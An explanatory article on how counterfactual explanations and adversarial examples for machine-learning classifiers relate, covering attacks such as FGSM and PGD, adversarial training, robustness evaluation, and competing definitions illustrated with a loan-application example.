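# Counterfactual examples and adversarial examples: how they are related, and whether training with counterfactuals makes classifiers harder to attack

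## Two reasons to change an input until the prediction changes

Counterfactual examples and adversarial examples are both inputs changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, gives them a different label. People make counterfactual examples to explain a decision or to improve a classifier's training, and adversarial examples to make a classifier fail. Research on counterfactual examples developed around the question of what institutions owe people whose cases a computer has decided, while research on adversarial examples developed separately, around computer security. The two fields share much of their mathematics, and researchers disagree about whether the two kinds of example are really the same thing. They also disagree about whether training a classifier with counterfactuals makes it harder to attack.

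### Classifiers, boundaries and distances

Most modern classifiers compute a score for every possible label and return the label with the highest score. The softmax function can then turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The scores depend on numbers called weights, which training adjusts to lower the loss, a number that grows as the predictions on labelled examples move away from the correct labels. The trainer calculates the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The trainer can also keep the weights fixed and calculate the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the small change to a photograph or a form that would raise the loss most.

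An input made of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and the decision boundary is the surface in that space where the prediction switches from one label to another. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2021) uses the example of a bank that decides on loans automatically. In the simplest version, the classifier uses only the applicant's salary and number of pets, so the boundary is a line on a flat chart. An applicant with one pet and a salary of €28,000 is just on the side where the loan is refused. Either €1,000 more in salary or two more pets would move the applicant across the boundary.

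The distance from an input to the boundary is its margin. *DeepFool* (2015) defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the label, so its attack on image classifiers is in effect a way to estimate the margin. It gives the example of a picture whose label changes from "whale" to "turtle". For the loan applicant, the margin depends on how many euros count as equal to one pet, which we can't determine from the chart alone.

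Three measures of distance are common in both literatures. Suppose a change alters three of an input's numbers by 1, 2 and 2. The L1 norm is the sum of the changes, 5. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of 1 + 4 + 4, which is 3. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, 2. The choice of measure affects which nearby input a search finds. Minimising L1 tends to alter only a few numbers, minimising L2 tends to spread small changes over many, and a limit on L∞ allows every number to change as long as no change exceeds the limit.

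An attacker's perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. If an image's pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.031 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to about three per cent of its range.

### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest L2 change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They succeeded on every sample they tried, with changes that are hard to see. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled several quite different pictures "ostrich" after such changes. With handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them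 still left 51% correctly classified, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size left none. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that the team had trained separately on different data, so an attacker may not need access to the classifier under attack. More than a decade later, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes pairs of pictures that look identical to the eye but receive different labels.

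Why should such small changes matter? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Move each of n inputs by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average size m, the score rises by εmn. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784, so the combined effect is 784 times that of an average single pixel, though no pixel has moved by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and built an attack on it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

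$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. The attacker calculates one gradient and changes every input number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The usual example is a photograph of a panda that the classifier labels "gibbon" after an invisible change of this kind. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces this example and also gives the targeted form, in which the attacker changes the input to lower the loss for a chosen wrong label.

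One step is a crude search because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the budget, moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

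### Adversarial training and the measurement of robustness

The obvious defence is to train on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss equally between ordinary digits and FGSM versions of them, and the error rate on FGSM-attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, and the error rate on attacked digits stayed between 86% and 91%. Training on small random changes was therefore nearly useless against this attack, and the gain came from training on the changes that do the most harm.

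Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack. It searches the set S of permitted perturbations for the δ that most raises the loss on an example x with label y, drawn from the data distribution D. The outer part is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of examples and then updates the weights on the results. The perturbed example keeps the label y, so adversarial training assumes that no perturbation in S changes the correct answer. This assumption is safe for faint pixel noise, but much less so for larger or more meaningful edits.

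Researchers measure the outcome by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack alters them within the budget. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks they tried. These figures are upper limits because a better attack can lower them. Testing with a poor attack can therefore make a classifier seem more robust than it is.

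A bad attack often fails because of gradient masking, in which the decision boundary is close but the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated this on a published defence. The classifier's scores were so large that the probability of the correct label was almost exactly one and the gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero, so PGD had no gradient to follow. When Croce and Hein divided all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, PGD found far more adversarial examples.

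Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that users don't have to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, and one of them uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the classifier's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers it fell by more than ten points. AutoAttack has since become a common test of robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench used it to rank over 120 defences. Robustness claims for any new training method, including those that use counterfactuals,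 deserve less trust when they rest on FGSM or a single run of PGD.

### A refused loan

In the fuller version of Freiesleben's example, a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website, which asks for her age, salary, capital, number of open loans and number of pets. The classifier turns her down. The bank could give her a counterfactual explanation by telling her that she would have received the loan with €5,000 more in yearly salary and one fewer open loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* because they tell a person something useful without describing the system's inner workings. They intended the explanations to help the person understand the decision, give grounds for contesting it, and show what would have to change for a better result. To produce one, the bank holds the classifier's weights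 fixed and searches for the nearest input with the desired outcome, which is broadly the same search that Szegedy and colleagues ran on images.

Nearness alone does not make an explanation good. It should mention few changes, since a person can hardly act on a list of forty. For this reason Wachter and colleagues recommended the L1 norm, with each feature's change divided by a measure of how much that feature varies in the data. (This also gives one answer to the question of how many euros equal a pet.)

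It should also be plausible, meaning that the altered input resembles real cases of its new class. Wachter and colleagues got implausible counterfactuals for a small network that predicted law students' grades. The data recorded a student's race as either 0 or 1, but a search with plain L2 distance returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) write that a loan applicant who follows the advice should end up with a profile like those of people who have repaid their loans.

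The changes should also be ones that a person can make. A young applicant, for example, cannot choose to be older. Freiesleben points out that even sound advice can become outdated, since by the time the woman has earned her pay rise, she may be five years older and the classifier may refuse her because of her age.

Now suppose that she wants the money and does not care how she gets it. The classifier has learned from past cases that people with more pets repay more often, perhaps because pets cost money and their owners tend to be wealthier, or because people with pets more often have children and are more reliable. She declares two pets that she does not own. Banks rarely ask for proof of pets, and she gets the loan. Her finances have not changed, so the classifier has made a mistake that she caused on purpose, and the false form is an adversarial example.

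The higher salary and the invented pets both move her application across the decision boundary, but only the higher salary also changes her ability to repay. The difference also depends on whether what she enters is true. If she entered the higher salary without earning it, she would be deceiving the bank, even though it would receive the same input as if she had earned it.

### What "counterfactual" means

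The loan example depends on the difference between a classifier's prediction and the true value of what it predicts. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) uses Ŷ for the prediction and Y for the true variable. The prediction is always an effect of the input, because the classifier computes one from the other, but the true variable can be a cause of the input. For example, a disease causes the symptoms recorded on a medical form, so changing the form doesn't change whether the patient has the disease. Writers on machine learning use "counterfactual" for changes to either the prediction or the true variable, often without saying which.

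A model counterfactual is an input close to the original for which the classifier makes a different prediction, whatever the input's true label. A counterfactual explanation is a model counterfactual shown to a person. In *Generalizability through Explainability*, Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) explicitly use "counterfactual" to mean a model counterfactual. They note that, for a classifier of birds and rabbits, a plausible counterfactual to a rabbit would have to show a beak, but they accept any input that changes the prediction, with or without a beak.

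A label-changing counterfactual is a nearby input whose true label differs from the original's, whatever the classifier's output. People usually have to make these by hand. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and vice versa, with no unnecessary edits. In one case, a scene went from "worst ever" to "wildest ever" and the rating from three stars to eight. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) represents this as changing an example (x, +1) to (x + z, −1), where z is the edit. Adversarial training also changes the input, but keeps the original label.

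A model counterfactual need not change the true label, as the form with the invented pets shows. An edit can also change the true label without changing the model's prediction, as happened with some of the film reviews. A recurrent neural network that Kaushik and colleagues had trained on unedited reviews classified 79.3% of unedited test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of the edited ones. It gave the other 44.3% of edited reviews their old label, although a reader would no longer do so.

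A third use comes from causal inference, where a counterfactual is the answer to a "what if" question about one particular case. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes finding that answer by inferring the background conditions from what happened, changing one variable in a causal model, and recomputing the outcome under the same conditions.

### Counterfactual regularisation and the question of robustness

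Regularisation ordinarily means any addition to training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Counterfactual regularisation, in a broad sense, covers every training method that adds counterfactuals to the loss or to the training data. Its main forms differ a good deal:

- Data augmentation adds label-changing counterfactuals to the training set under their new labels, as Kaushik and colleagues did with the film reviews.
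- CF-Reg, the method of Giorgi and colleagues, adds a loss term that rewards distance between each input and its model counterfactual.
- Counterfactual training, the method of Altmeyer and colleagues, generates model counterfactuals while training is under way and uses them in two loss terms, one for plausibility and one for resistance to attack.
- Gradient alignment, which Altmeyer and colleagues trace to Teney and colleagues, takes pairs of similar examples with different labels and pushes the classifier's input gradient to line up with the difference between them.
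- Joint training, as in the CounterNet system of Guo and colleagues, couples the classifier to a second component that learns to produce counterfactuals and feeds them back to it.

Training with counterfactuals may make a classifier harder to attack. If training moves the decision boundary away from the data, an attacker has to change an input more to cross it. If training teaches the classifier to rely on salary and ignore pets, an attacker can no longer change the prediction by lying about pets. Altmeyer and colleagues report that robustness to adversarial examples improved "across the board" in their experiments.

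A more sceptical explanation is that the gain comes from adversarial training, in methods that include it. For example, the objective of Altmeyer and colleagues penalises errors on half-finished counterfactuals, which the method treats as adversarial examples. This penalty should make a classifier more robust even if the finished counterfactuals contribute nothing. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to remove the penalty and attack the classifier again.

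The remaining answer is that robustness and counterfactuals conflict. The loan applicant wants a modest rise in salary to change the prediction, while a defender wants the prediction to withstand any change an attacker can make. If both measure distance in the same way, moving the boundary closer to the applicant also makes the classifier easier to attack. The conflict is milder if training can make the prediction easier to change through salary and harder to change through pets, but someone must then specify which changes are honest. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani openly accepted some loss of robustness. Altmeyer and colleagues describe the method as an adaptation of adversarial training that deliberately makes the classifier susceptible to targeted changes in the applicant's favour, in order to guarantee rejected applicants a way to a favourable decision.

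## The view that they are the same mathematical object

The case for treating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as one thing begins with how people compute them. The bank and the attacker both look for an input x′ that is close to the original x and receives a chosen prediction y′. These aims conflict, since the closest input to x is x itself, which has the wrong prediction. The usual solution is to add the two together and minimise the sum:

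$$\min_{x'}\; \mathrm{loss}\big(f(x'),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

Here f is the classifier, the loss penalizes missing the desired prediction, d is a distance, and λ sets the weight on distance. Altmeyer and colleagues write that counterfactual explanations typically come from variations of this problem. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls it the most common approach and credits it to Wachter and colleagues.

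The formula appeared earlier in the literature on attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes how Szegedy and colleagues had already minimised a weighted distance plus a loss for the label they wanted. One superficial difference is that Szegedy and colleagues weighted the distance, while Wachter and colleagues weighted the loss. Dividing the whole sum by a positive constant doesn't change which input minimises it, so a large weight on the loss is equivalent to a small weight on the distance.

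### "A counterfactual by a different name"

Wachter and colleagues themselves called DeepFool's smallest label-altering change "a counterfactual by a different name". Philosophers often analyse a counterfactual statement by asking what happens in the closest possible world where its condition holds. If each input stands for a world, the closest world with a different label is the input reached by the smallest change that alters the label. Wachter and colleagues welcomed the overlap because attack researchers had already developed fast searches that work on very large networks.

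Wachter and colleagues did attach two conditions. The distance measure must favour changing few variables, whereas most attacks make tiny changes to many, and the altered input must be a possible world. They thought it at least as important for a counterfactual to be possible as to be close to the original input, and adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could describe that space better.

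Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that neither condition separates the two kinds of example. They write both as the problem of minimising d(x, x′) subject to the classifier giving x′ the target label. Changing the distance changes the answer but not the kind of problem. They then ask how the same calculation can make a loan decision clear to anybody and also produce images whose labels baffle experts, a puzzle they call the explanatory divide.

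Browne and Swift reply that changing only a few features is not enough to make an example an explanation, because an attack can change just as few. They cite Su and colleagues, who could usually make a network give a wrong label by changing a single pixel. A viewer can find that pixel and still learn nothing about why the label changed. On whether adversarial images belong to a possible world, Browne and Swift point out that people see manipulated pictures every day, and that some adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a poor camera. They concede that such precise noise would be unlikely to occur by chance.

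Their own answer to the puzzle is that the input features differ in meaning, although the search algorithm processes them all as lists of numbers. People already cite income, grade-point average and body-mass index as reasons, but not the redness of one pixel. A counterfactual that changes a job applicant's race would therefore explain a hiring decision, even if it also showed that the decision was indefensible.

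For images, Browne and Swift suggest describing the change in terms of a network's internal units, if people can identify what those units mean. In their invented example, a picture is labelled "building" because a unit that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". In 2020 they thought such explanations were a long way off. Olah and colleagues had found a unit that responded to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

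This is a convincing account of why a noisy image explains so little, but an input with meaningful features can still do harm. The number of pets on a loan form is a meaningful feature, and a form with two invented pets both reveals something about the classifier and deceives the bank. On Browne and Swift's view, the same altered form can be an explanation when the bank shows it to the applicant and an attack when she submits it. *EMAP* (2019) defines explanations in a way that makes the two identical. It presents a neural network that explains a black-box classifier's decision by returning the smallest adversarial perturbation of the input.

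### The linear case, worked through

Two methods can have similar objectives and still return different answers. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, therefore compared the answers themselves. They assumed that near x the score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, with the decision boundary where the score is zero, and they measured distance by the squared L2 norm. If δ is the change to the input and s is the score the search is aiming for, Wachter's method minimises

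$$\big(w\cdot(x+\delta) + b - s\big)^2 + \lambda\,\|\delta\|^2$$

Any part of δ at right angles to w adds distance without affecting the score, so the best δ must be a multiple of w. Setting the derivative with respect to that multiple to zero gives a closed form, an exact answer that needs no search:

$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda + \|w\|^2}\; w$$

*DeepFool* has its own closed form for a linear classifier. It takes the shortest path to the boundary, which is the perpendicular one:

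$$\delta_{\mathrm{DF}} = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\; w$$

Both changes point along w, and they are equal when s and λ are both zero.

With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), the score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and ‖w‖² is 25. DeepFool changes x by −10/25 times w, which is (−1.2, −1.6), a distance of 2. The score at the new point, (0.8, −0.6), is zero, so in practice an attacker goes slightly further to cross the boundary. Wachter's method with a target score of 0 changes x by −10w/(λ + 25). At λ = 0 this is the same as DeepFool's step. At λ = 25 the change is (−0.6, −0.8), which moves x only halfway to the boundary. The score there is 5, so the prediction has not changed and the result isn't a counterfactual.

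For any λ above zero, the step falls short, so the equivalence holds only in the limit as λ goes to zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues state this condition in the published paper. In an earlier preprint, they instead gave an "optimal" value, λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), after dropping a factor of 1/λ from a matrix inverse. In the example, that value is 25/24, and putting it into the correct closed form leaves a score of 0.4.

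Wachter and colleagues' own procedure moves towards this limit. They raise the weight on the prediction penalty until the new input's prediction is close enough to the target, which amounts to lowering λ towards zero. The counterfactual also depends on the target score. A bank might want to aim beyond the boundary to give the applicant some room for error. With a target of −1 in the example, the counterfactual lies 0.2 further along the same line than DeepFool's point.

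The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the distance plus c times a penalty that drops to zero once the label has changed. With the squared L2 distance in the example, the attack moves x by −cw for small values of c. At c = 0.2 it gets halfway to the boundary, and at c = 0.4 it reaches the same point as DeepFool. Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c for which the attack succeeds, which here is 0.4. In 70% of cases on real networks, this rule gave a distance within 5% of the best found by searching over c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

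Pawelczyk and colleagues also proved upper limits on how far apart the counterfactual and the adversarial example can be when λ is not zero. These limits are much weaker than the closed forms. At λ = 1 in the example, the two are less than 0.08 apart, while the limit is 48. As λ shrinks, the true gap disappears but the limit grows without bound. The finding that no pair on real data exceeded the limits is therefore weak evidence of similarity.

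The closed form is also useful in training because it gives the distance to a counterfactual without a search. CF-Reg relies on a calculation of this kind. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) describes a "strict relationship" between counterfactual and adversarial examples but says their goals diverge.

### Searching through a generative model

To avoid implausible inputs, some methods search through a generative model, which is trained to produce data like its training set. An encoder turns an input into a short list of numbers, its code, and a decoder turns a code back into an input. The search makes a small change to the code, decodes it, and checks whether the classifier now gives a different label. Every candidate comes from the decoder, so it should look roughly like real data.

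Researchers studying explanations and researchers studying attacks both arrived at this idea. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, uses a variational autoencoder, which learns its encoder and decoder together. The natural adversarial attack (NAE), by Zhao and colleagues, originally used a generative adversarial network, with a separately trained "inverter" as the encoder. Both methods search for the smallest change in the code that alters the prediction.

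C-CHVAE can also hold protected features, such as age, fixed. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that when it holds none fixed, and C-CHVAE and NAE use the same encoder and decoder, their objectives are identical. The proof is one substitution, since the distance between the old code and the new one, which NAE minimises, equals the size of the change, which C-CHVAE minimises. It does not require the classifier to be linear. The two methods can still return different inputs, because both sample codes at random within a radius that they widen until one changes the classifier's prediction.

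This result answers part of Wachter and colleagues' objection about possible worlds. An attacker can require plausible inputs just as a bank can, so plausibility is not unique to explanations.

### Tests on loan, income and bail data

Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran the methods on three datasets about people. Adult covers 48,842 people, and the classifier predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 defendants and concerns bail decisions, and German Credit covers 1,000 credit applications. The researchers trained a logistic regression, whose score is linear, and a small neural network on each dataset, then searched for changes that would turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one. Every method used L2 distance and could change every feature.

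For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A value of 1 means two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The table gives the averages, with "C–W" standing for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Data and classifier | Wachter and C–W | Wachter and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and NAE | Wachter and NAE | C-CHVAE and DeepFool |
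|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

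The first three columns compare a counterfactual method with an attack that searches in the same way, and the correlations range from 0.88 to 1.00. In the last two, one method searches the features directly and the other uses a generative model, and the correlations range from 0.44 to 0.83. How a method searches therefore predicts its output better than whether it was designed to explain or to deceive. This is probably the best empirical evidence for the view that counterfactual and adversarial examples are the same mathematical object.

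Some of the agreement comes from the set-up. NAE used C-CHVAE's encoder and decoder in the comparison, so the near-perfect match between the two methods is roughly what the proof predicts. The comparison also used L2 distance instead of the weighted L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend.

The logistic regression averages, 0.91 and 0.92, are a little lower than they should be. With a linear score, Wachter's method and DeepFool both move along w, so they should rank the features identically whatever the value of λ. The shortfall must come from something the closed forms leave out, perhaps an optimiser that stopped early.

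Pawelczyk and colleagues were uneasy about their findings. They asked whether anyone wants explanations to resemble attacks, and whether decision makers who issue such explanations are tricking their own models.

### How far the identity extends

The closed forms depend on the score being close to linear between x and the new input. Carlini and Wagner provide some support for this, using 1,000 handwritten digits and 1,000 small photographs. They followed the straight line from each image to its adversarial version and found that the target label's score changed almost linearly along it, with a correlation above 0.9. But the adversarial versions were very close to the original images. In Wachter and colleagues' example of a counterfactual explanation, an applicant's income has to rise from £30,000 to £45,000, and a linear approximation is less trustworthy over such a distance.

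With a curved boundary, there may also be several nearby inputs that change the classifier's output. Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points and suggest giving people more than one counterfactual, since the closest may not be the most useful. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* uses the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that one outcome can have several valid explanations that disagree with each other. An attacker, however, needs only one input that works. A method that returns a varied set and one that returns only the nearest point may therefore share an objective but give different outputs.

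The distance has to match as well. In the worked example, suppose that both features vary equally in the data, so that Wachter's recommended distance is the L1 norm. The nearest point on the boundary is then (2, −1.5), reached by lowering only the second number by 2.5, whereas DeepFool gives (0.8, −0.6). The search also gives (2, −1.5) under L2 if the first number is the applicant's age and may not be changed. An attacker could adopt either rule, and the answers would then match again. So the two problems are identical only when they use the same distance and constraints, and in practice the two fields often choose different ones.

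These choices can change what the result looks like. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) starts from ordinary adversarial attacks on image classifiers, which by themselves would produce faint noise. It passes them through a diffusion model, a generator that makes realistic images by removing noise step by step. This is meant to filter out changes unlike anything in real images, and the refined attacks then serve as explanations. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) also builds on the shared aim of attacks and explanations, to change the prediction. It uses causal information to guide an attack and produce its explanations. Both methods turn an attack into an explanation by further restricting the search, and NAE shows that attackers can impose such restrictions too.

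The strongest version of the view is therefore that the two fields study one family of optimisation problems, and that no choice of distance or constraint belongs to only one of them. However, the formula includes the classifier's prediction for the new input but not that input's true label. Freiesleben argues that the true label and the amount of distance each field tolerates together separate adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations.

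## The view that the true label separates them

Freiesleben argues that the optimisation problem cannot define either counterfactuals or adversarial examples, because one formula can produce things of different kinds. For comparison, searching a smooth curve for flat points finds both peaks and troughs. On this view, the main difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples is the true label of the new input.

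### Four definitions

Take a classifier f, an input x and a measure of distance d. Freiesleben defines four terms, each in the plain sense of a point in the input space:

- An alternative to x is any input x′ for which the classifier makes a different prediction.
- An ε-alternative is an alternative whose distance from x is less than ε.
- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x. Several may tie.
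- An adversarial is an ε-alternative that the classifier gets wrong.

An adversarial therefore meets three conditions at once:

$$d(x,x')<\varepsilon,\qquad f(x')\neq f(x),\qquad f(x')\neq y_{\mathrm{true}}(x')$$

The true label is the answer the classifier should give for x′, usually according to human experts. Freiesleben uses the terms "counterfactual explanation" and "adversarial example" only for presentations of points like x′.

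The simple loan chart shows that an adversarial example need not be a counterfactual. An applicant with one pet needs either €1,000 more in salary or two more pets to get the loan. If distance is the sum of the changes, and €1,000 counts as much as one pet, the higher salary is at distance 1 and the extra pets are at distance 2. Both are alternatives, but only the higher salary is a counterfactual. Suppose that ε is 3 and the applicant would not repay. If she invents the two pets, the bank approves a loan it should have refused, so her form is an adversarial example but not a counterfactual. If ε were 1.5, the form would be too far away to be an adversarial example either.

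Freiesleben adds that a counterfactual exists whenever an alternative does. This is not quite true for continuous inputs. If points exactly on the decision boundary keep the old label, every alternative has another slightly closer to the original input, so none is closest. This rarely matters in practice because computers store numbers with limited precision.

### A classifier that makes no mistakes

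The main argument against treating the two as identical uses an imaginary classifier of handwritten digits that correctly labels every input that has a right answer. A search starting from a picture of a 3 can still find a counterfactual, such as a similar-looking 9 that the classifier correctly labels 9. But the classifier has no adversarial examples, because it can't be fooled. Freiesleben concludes that the two are different kinds of thing, since counterfactuals can exist where adversarial examples cannot.

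The argument works only if "adversarial" already implies a mistake. When Wachter and colleagues called DeepFool's smallest label-altering change a counterfactual, they were using a definition based only on the prediction, and many inputs to a perfect classifier meet that definition. They could accept the example and reply that the two sides mean different things by "adversarial". Freiesleben still seems right about how the word is used, because an attacker gains nothing from a picture of a 9 that the classifier labels 9.

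### Closeness, and a summary that needs correcting

The second difference is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original. Suppose the bank could show a woman it refused either of two counterfactuals, identical except that the more distant one also changes her gender to male. The classifier's decision doesn't depend on gender here, but the more distant counterfactual would make her think it did. An attacker has no such reason to use the closest input, and adversarial examples further past the decision boundary often work better against other classifiers too. Freiesleben considers this the less important difference, because a counterfactual that isn't the closest may still explain something, whereas an input that the classifier labels correctly isn't an attack.

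Pawelczyk and colleagues write that Freiesleben treats adversarial examples as a subclass of counterfactual explanations. This is accurate for the first version of Freiesleben's paper, from September 2020, which stated as a theorem that every adversarial example is a counterfactual explanation. The proof took one line, because that version defined an adversarial example as a counterfactual that the classifier gets wrong. In the journal version of October 2021, Freiesleben considers the same conclusion and says that it would be "drawn too early", because adversarial examples need not be the closest alternatives. Pawelczyk and colleagues first posted their paper in June 2021, before the journal version came out.

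The journal version is not fully consistent. Its closing discussion still describes adversarials as "special cases of (more distal) misclassified counterfactuals", but under its formal definitions the two classes overlap and neither contains the other. The invented pets are an adversarial but not a counterfactual, and the real 9 is the reverse. Adversarials are a subclass only of model counterfactuals, which need not be the closest.

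### Prediction and true label

If we set closeness aside, we can sort altered inputs by whether the prediction changes and whether the true label changes. The table assumes the classifier classified the original input correctly.

| | True label changes | True label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction changes** | Model counterfactual that is also label-changing: an 8 redrawn as a real 9 | Ordinary adversarial example: the panda labelled "gibbon", or the form with invented pets |
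| **Prediction stays the same** | Invariance-based adversarial example: a bad review rewritten as a good one that the classifier still labels negative | Harmless variation: a slightly brighter photograph |

The top row contains all the model counterfactuals, and the left column contains all the label-changing ones. The 8 comes from Freiesleben's first version, in which removing the lower-left stroke leaves a picture that both people and the classifier read as a 9. With more than two labels, the top-left cell can also contain mistakes. If the classifier read the new 9 as a 4, the prediction and the true label would both have changed, but the classifier would still be wrong.

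In the bottom-left cell, the true label changes but the classifier's prediction does not. Freiesleben's definition excludes these inputs because an adversarial must first be an alternative, meaning an input that receives a new prediction. This looks like a gap, since someone who alters a 3 into an 8 on a form, knowing that the machine will still read it as a 3, is exploiting an error as much as someone who adds noise to an image of a panda.

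### Hard cases

Some inputs have no true label, because experts disagree about them or because they make no sense. Freiesleben mentions applicants with a negative number of pets or five million pets. Such inputs can't be adversarial by definition, even if the bank's website accepts the form and pays out.

The applicant who invents pets raises a related difficulty, because the form alone doesn't determine the right decision. The true label of a digit depends only on the picture, but two loan applicants can submit identical forms, one truthfully and the other not. If people with three pets repay more often, approval may be the best decision based on the form and still be wrong for this applicant. The definition gives a true label to the input, so to count her form as adversarial we have to consider the person who sent it as well.

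The original prediction may also have been wrong. Suppose the bank refuses someone who would have repaid, and she then gets the loan by listing pets she doesn't have. She deceived the bank, but its new decision is correct, so on this view her form is not an adversarial example. When there are only two possible labels, the same is true of every change that reverses a wrong prediction without changing the true label. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where this verdict is clearly right. A classifier wrongly files a paper under theoretical mathematics because the data lack its links to AI conferences, and adding a link corrects the prediction.

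This view requires someone to decide what the true label is. People can do this by looking at a picture of a digit, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The problem also arises in chemistry. *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) separates counterfactuals from "mere adversarial examples" by requiring that the prediction for the altered molecule be close to its true value, but acknowledges that this is difficult to check. Even for images, the true label may depend more on human perception than it seems. Freiesleben cites Ilyas and colleagues, who found that adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label well but that people do not use.

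Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels are often expensive or unknown, and suggests defining an adversarial example causally instead, as a small change to causally irrelevant features that unjustly alters the prediction. This definition fits the example of the invented pets, because it can be applied without knowing whether the applicant would repay. However, it requires knowing which features cause what, and causal models may not be a suitable way to describe individual pixels at all.

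### Aim, plausibility and size of change

*Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* instead distinguishes the two by aim, saying that people craft adversarial examples to jeopardise a model and counterfactuals to understand it. Freiesleben objects that a definition should not depend on anyone's intentions, and that the aims overlap anyway. An applicant may want an explanation so that she can trick the bank, and an engineer may study attacks to understand a classifier. The first objection may be too strict, since "attack" ordinarily implies a purpose. But knowing why someone made an input doesn't help an engineer determine whether it exposes an error.

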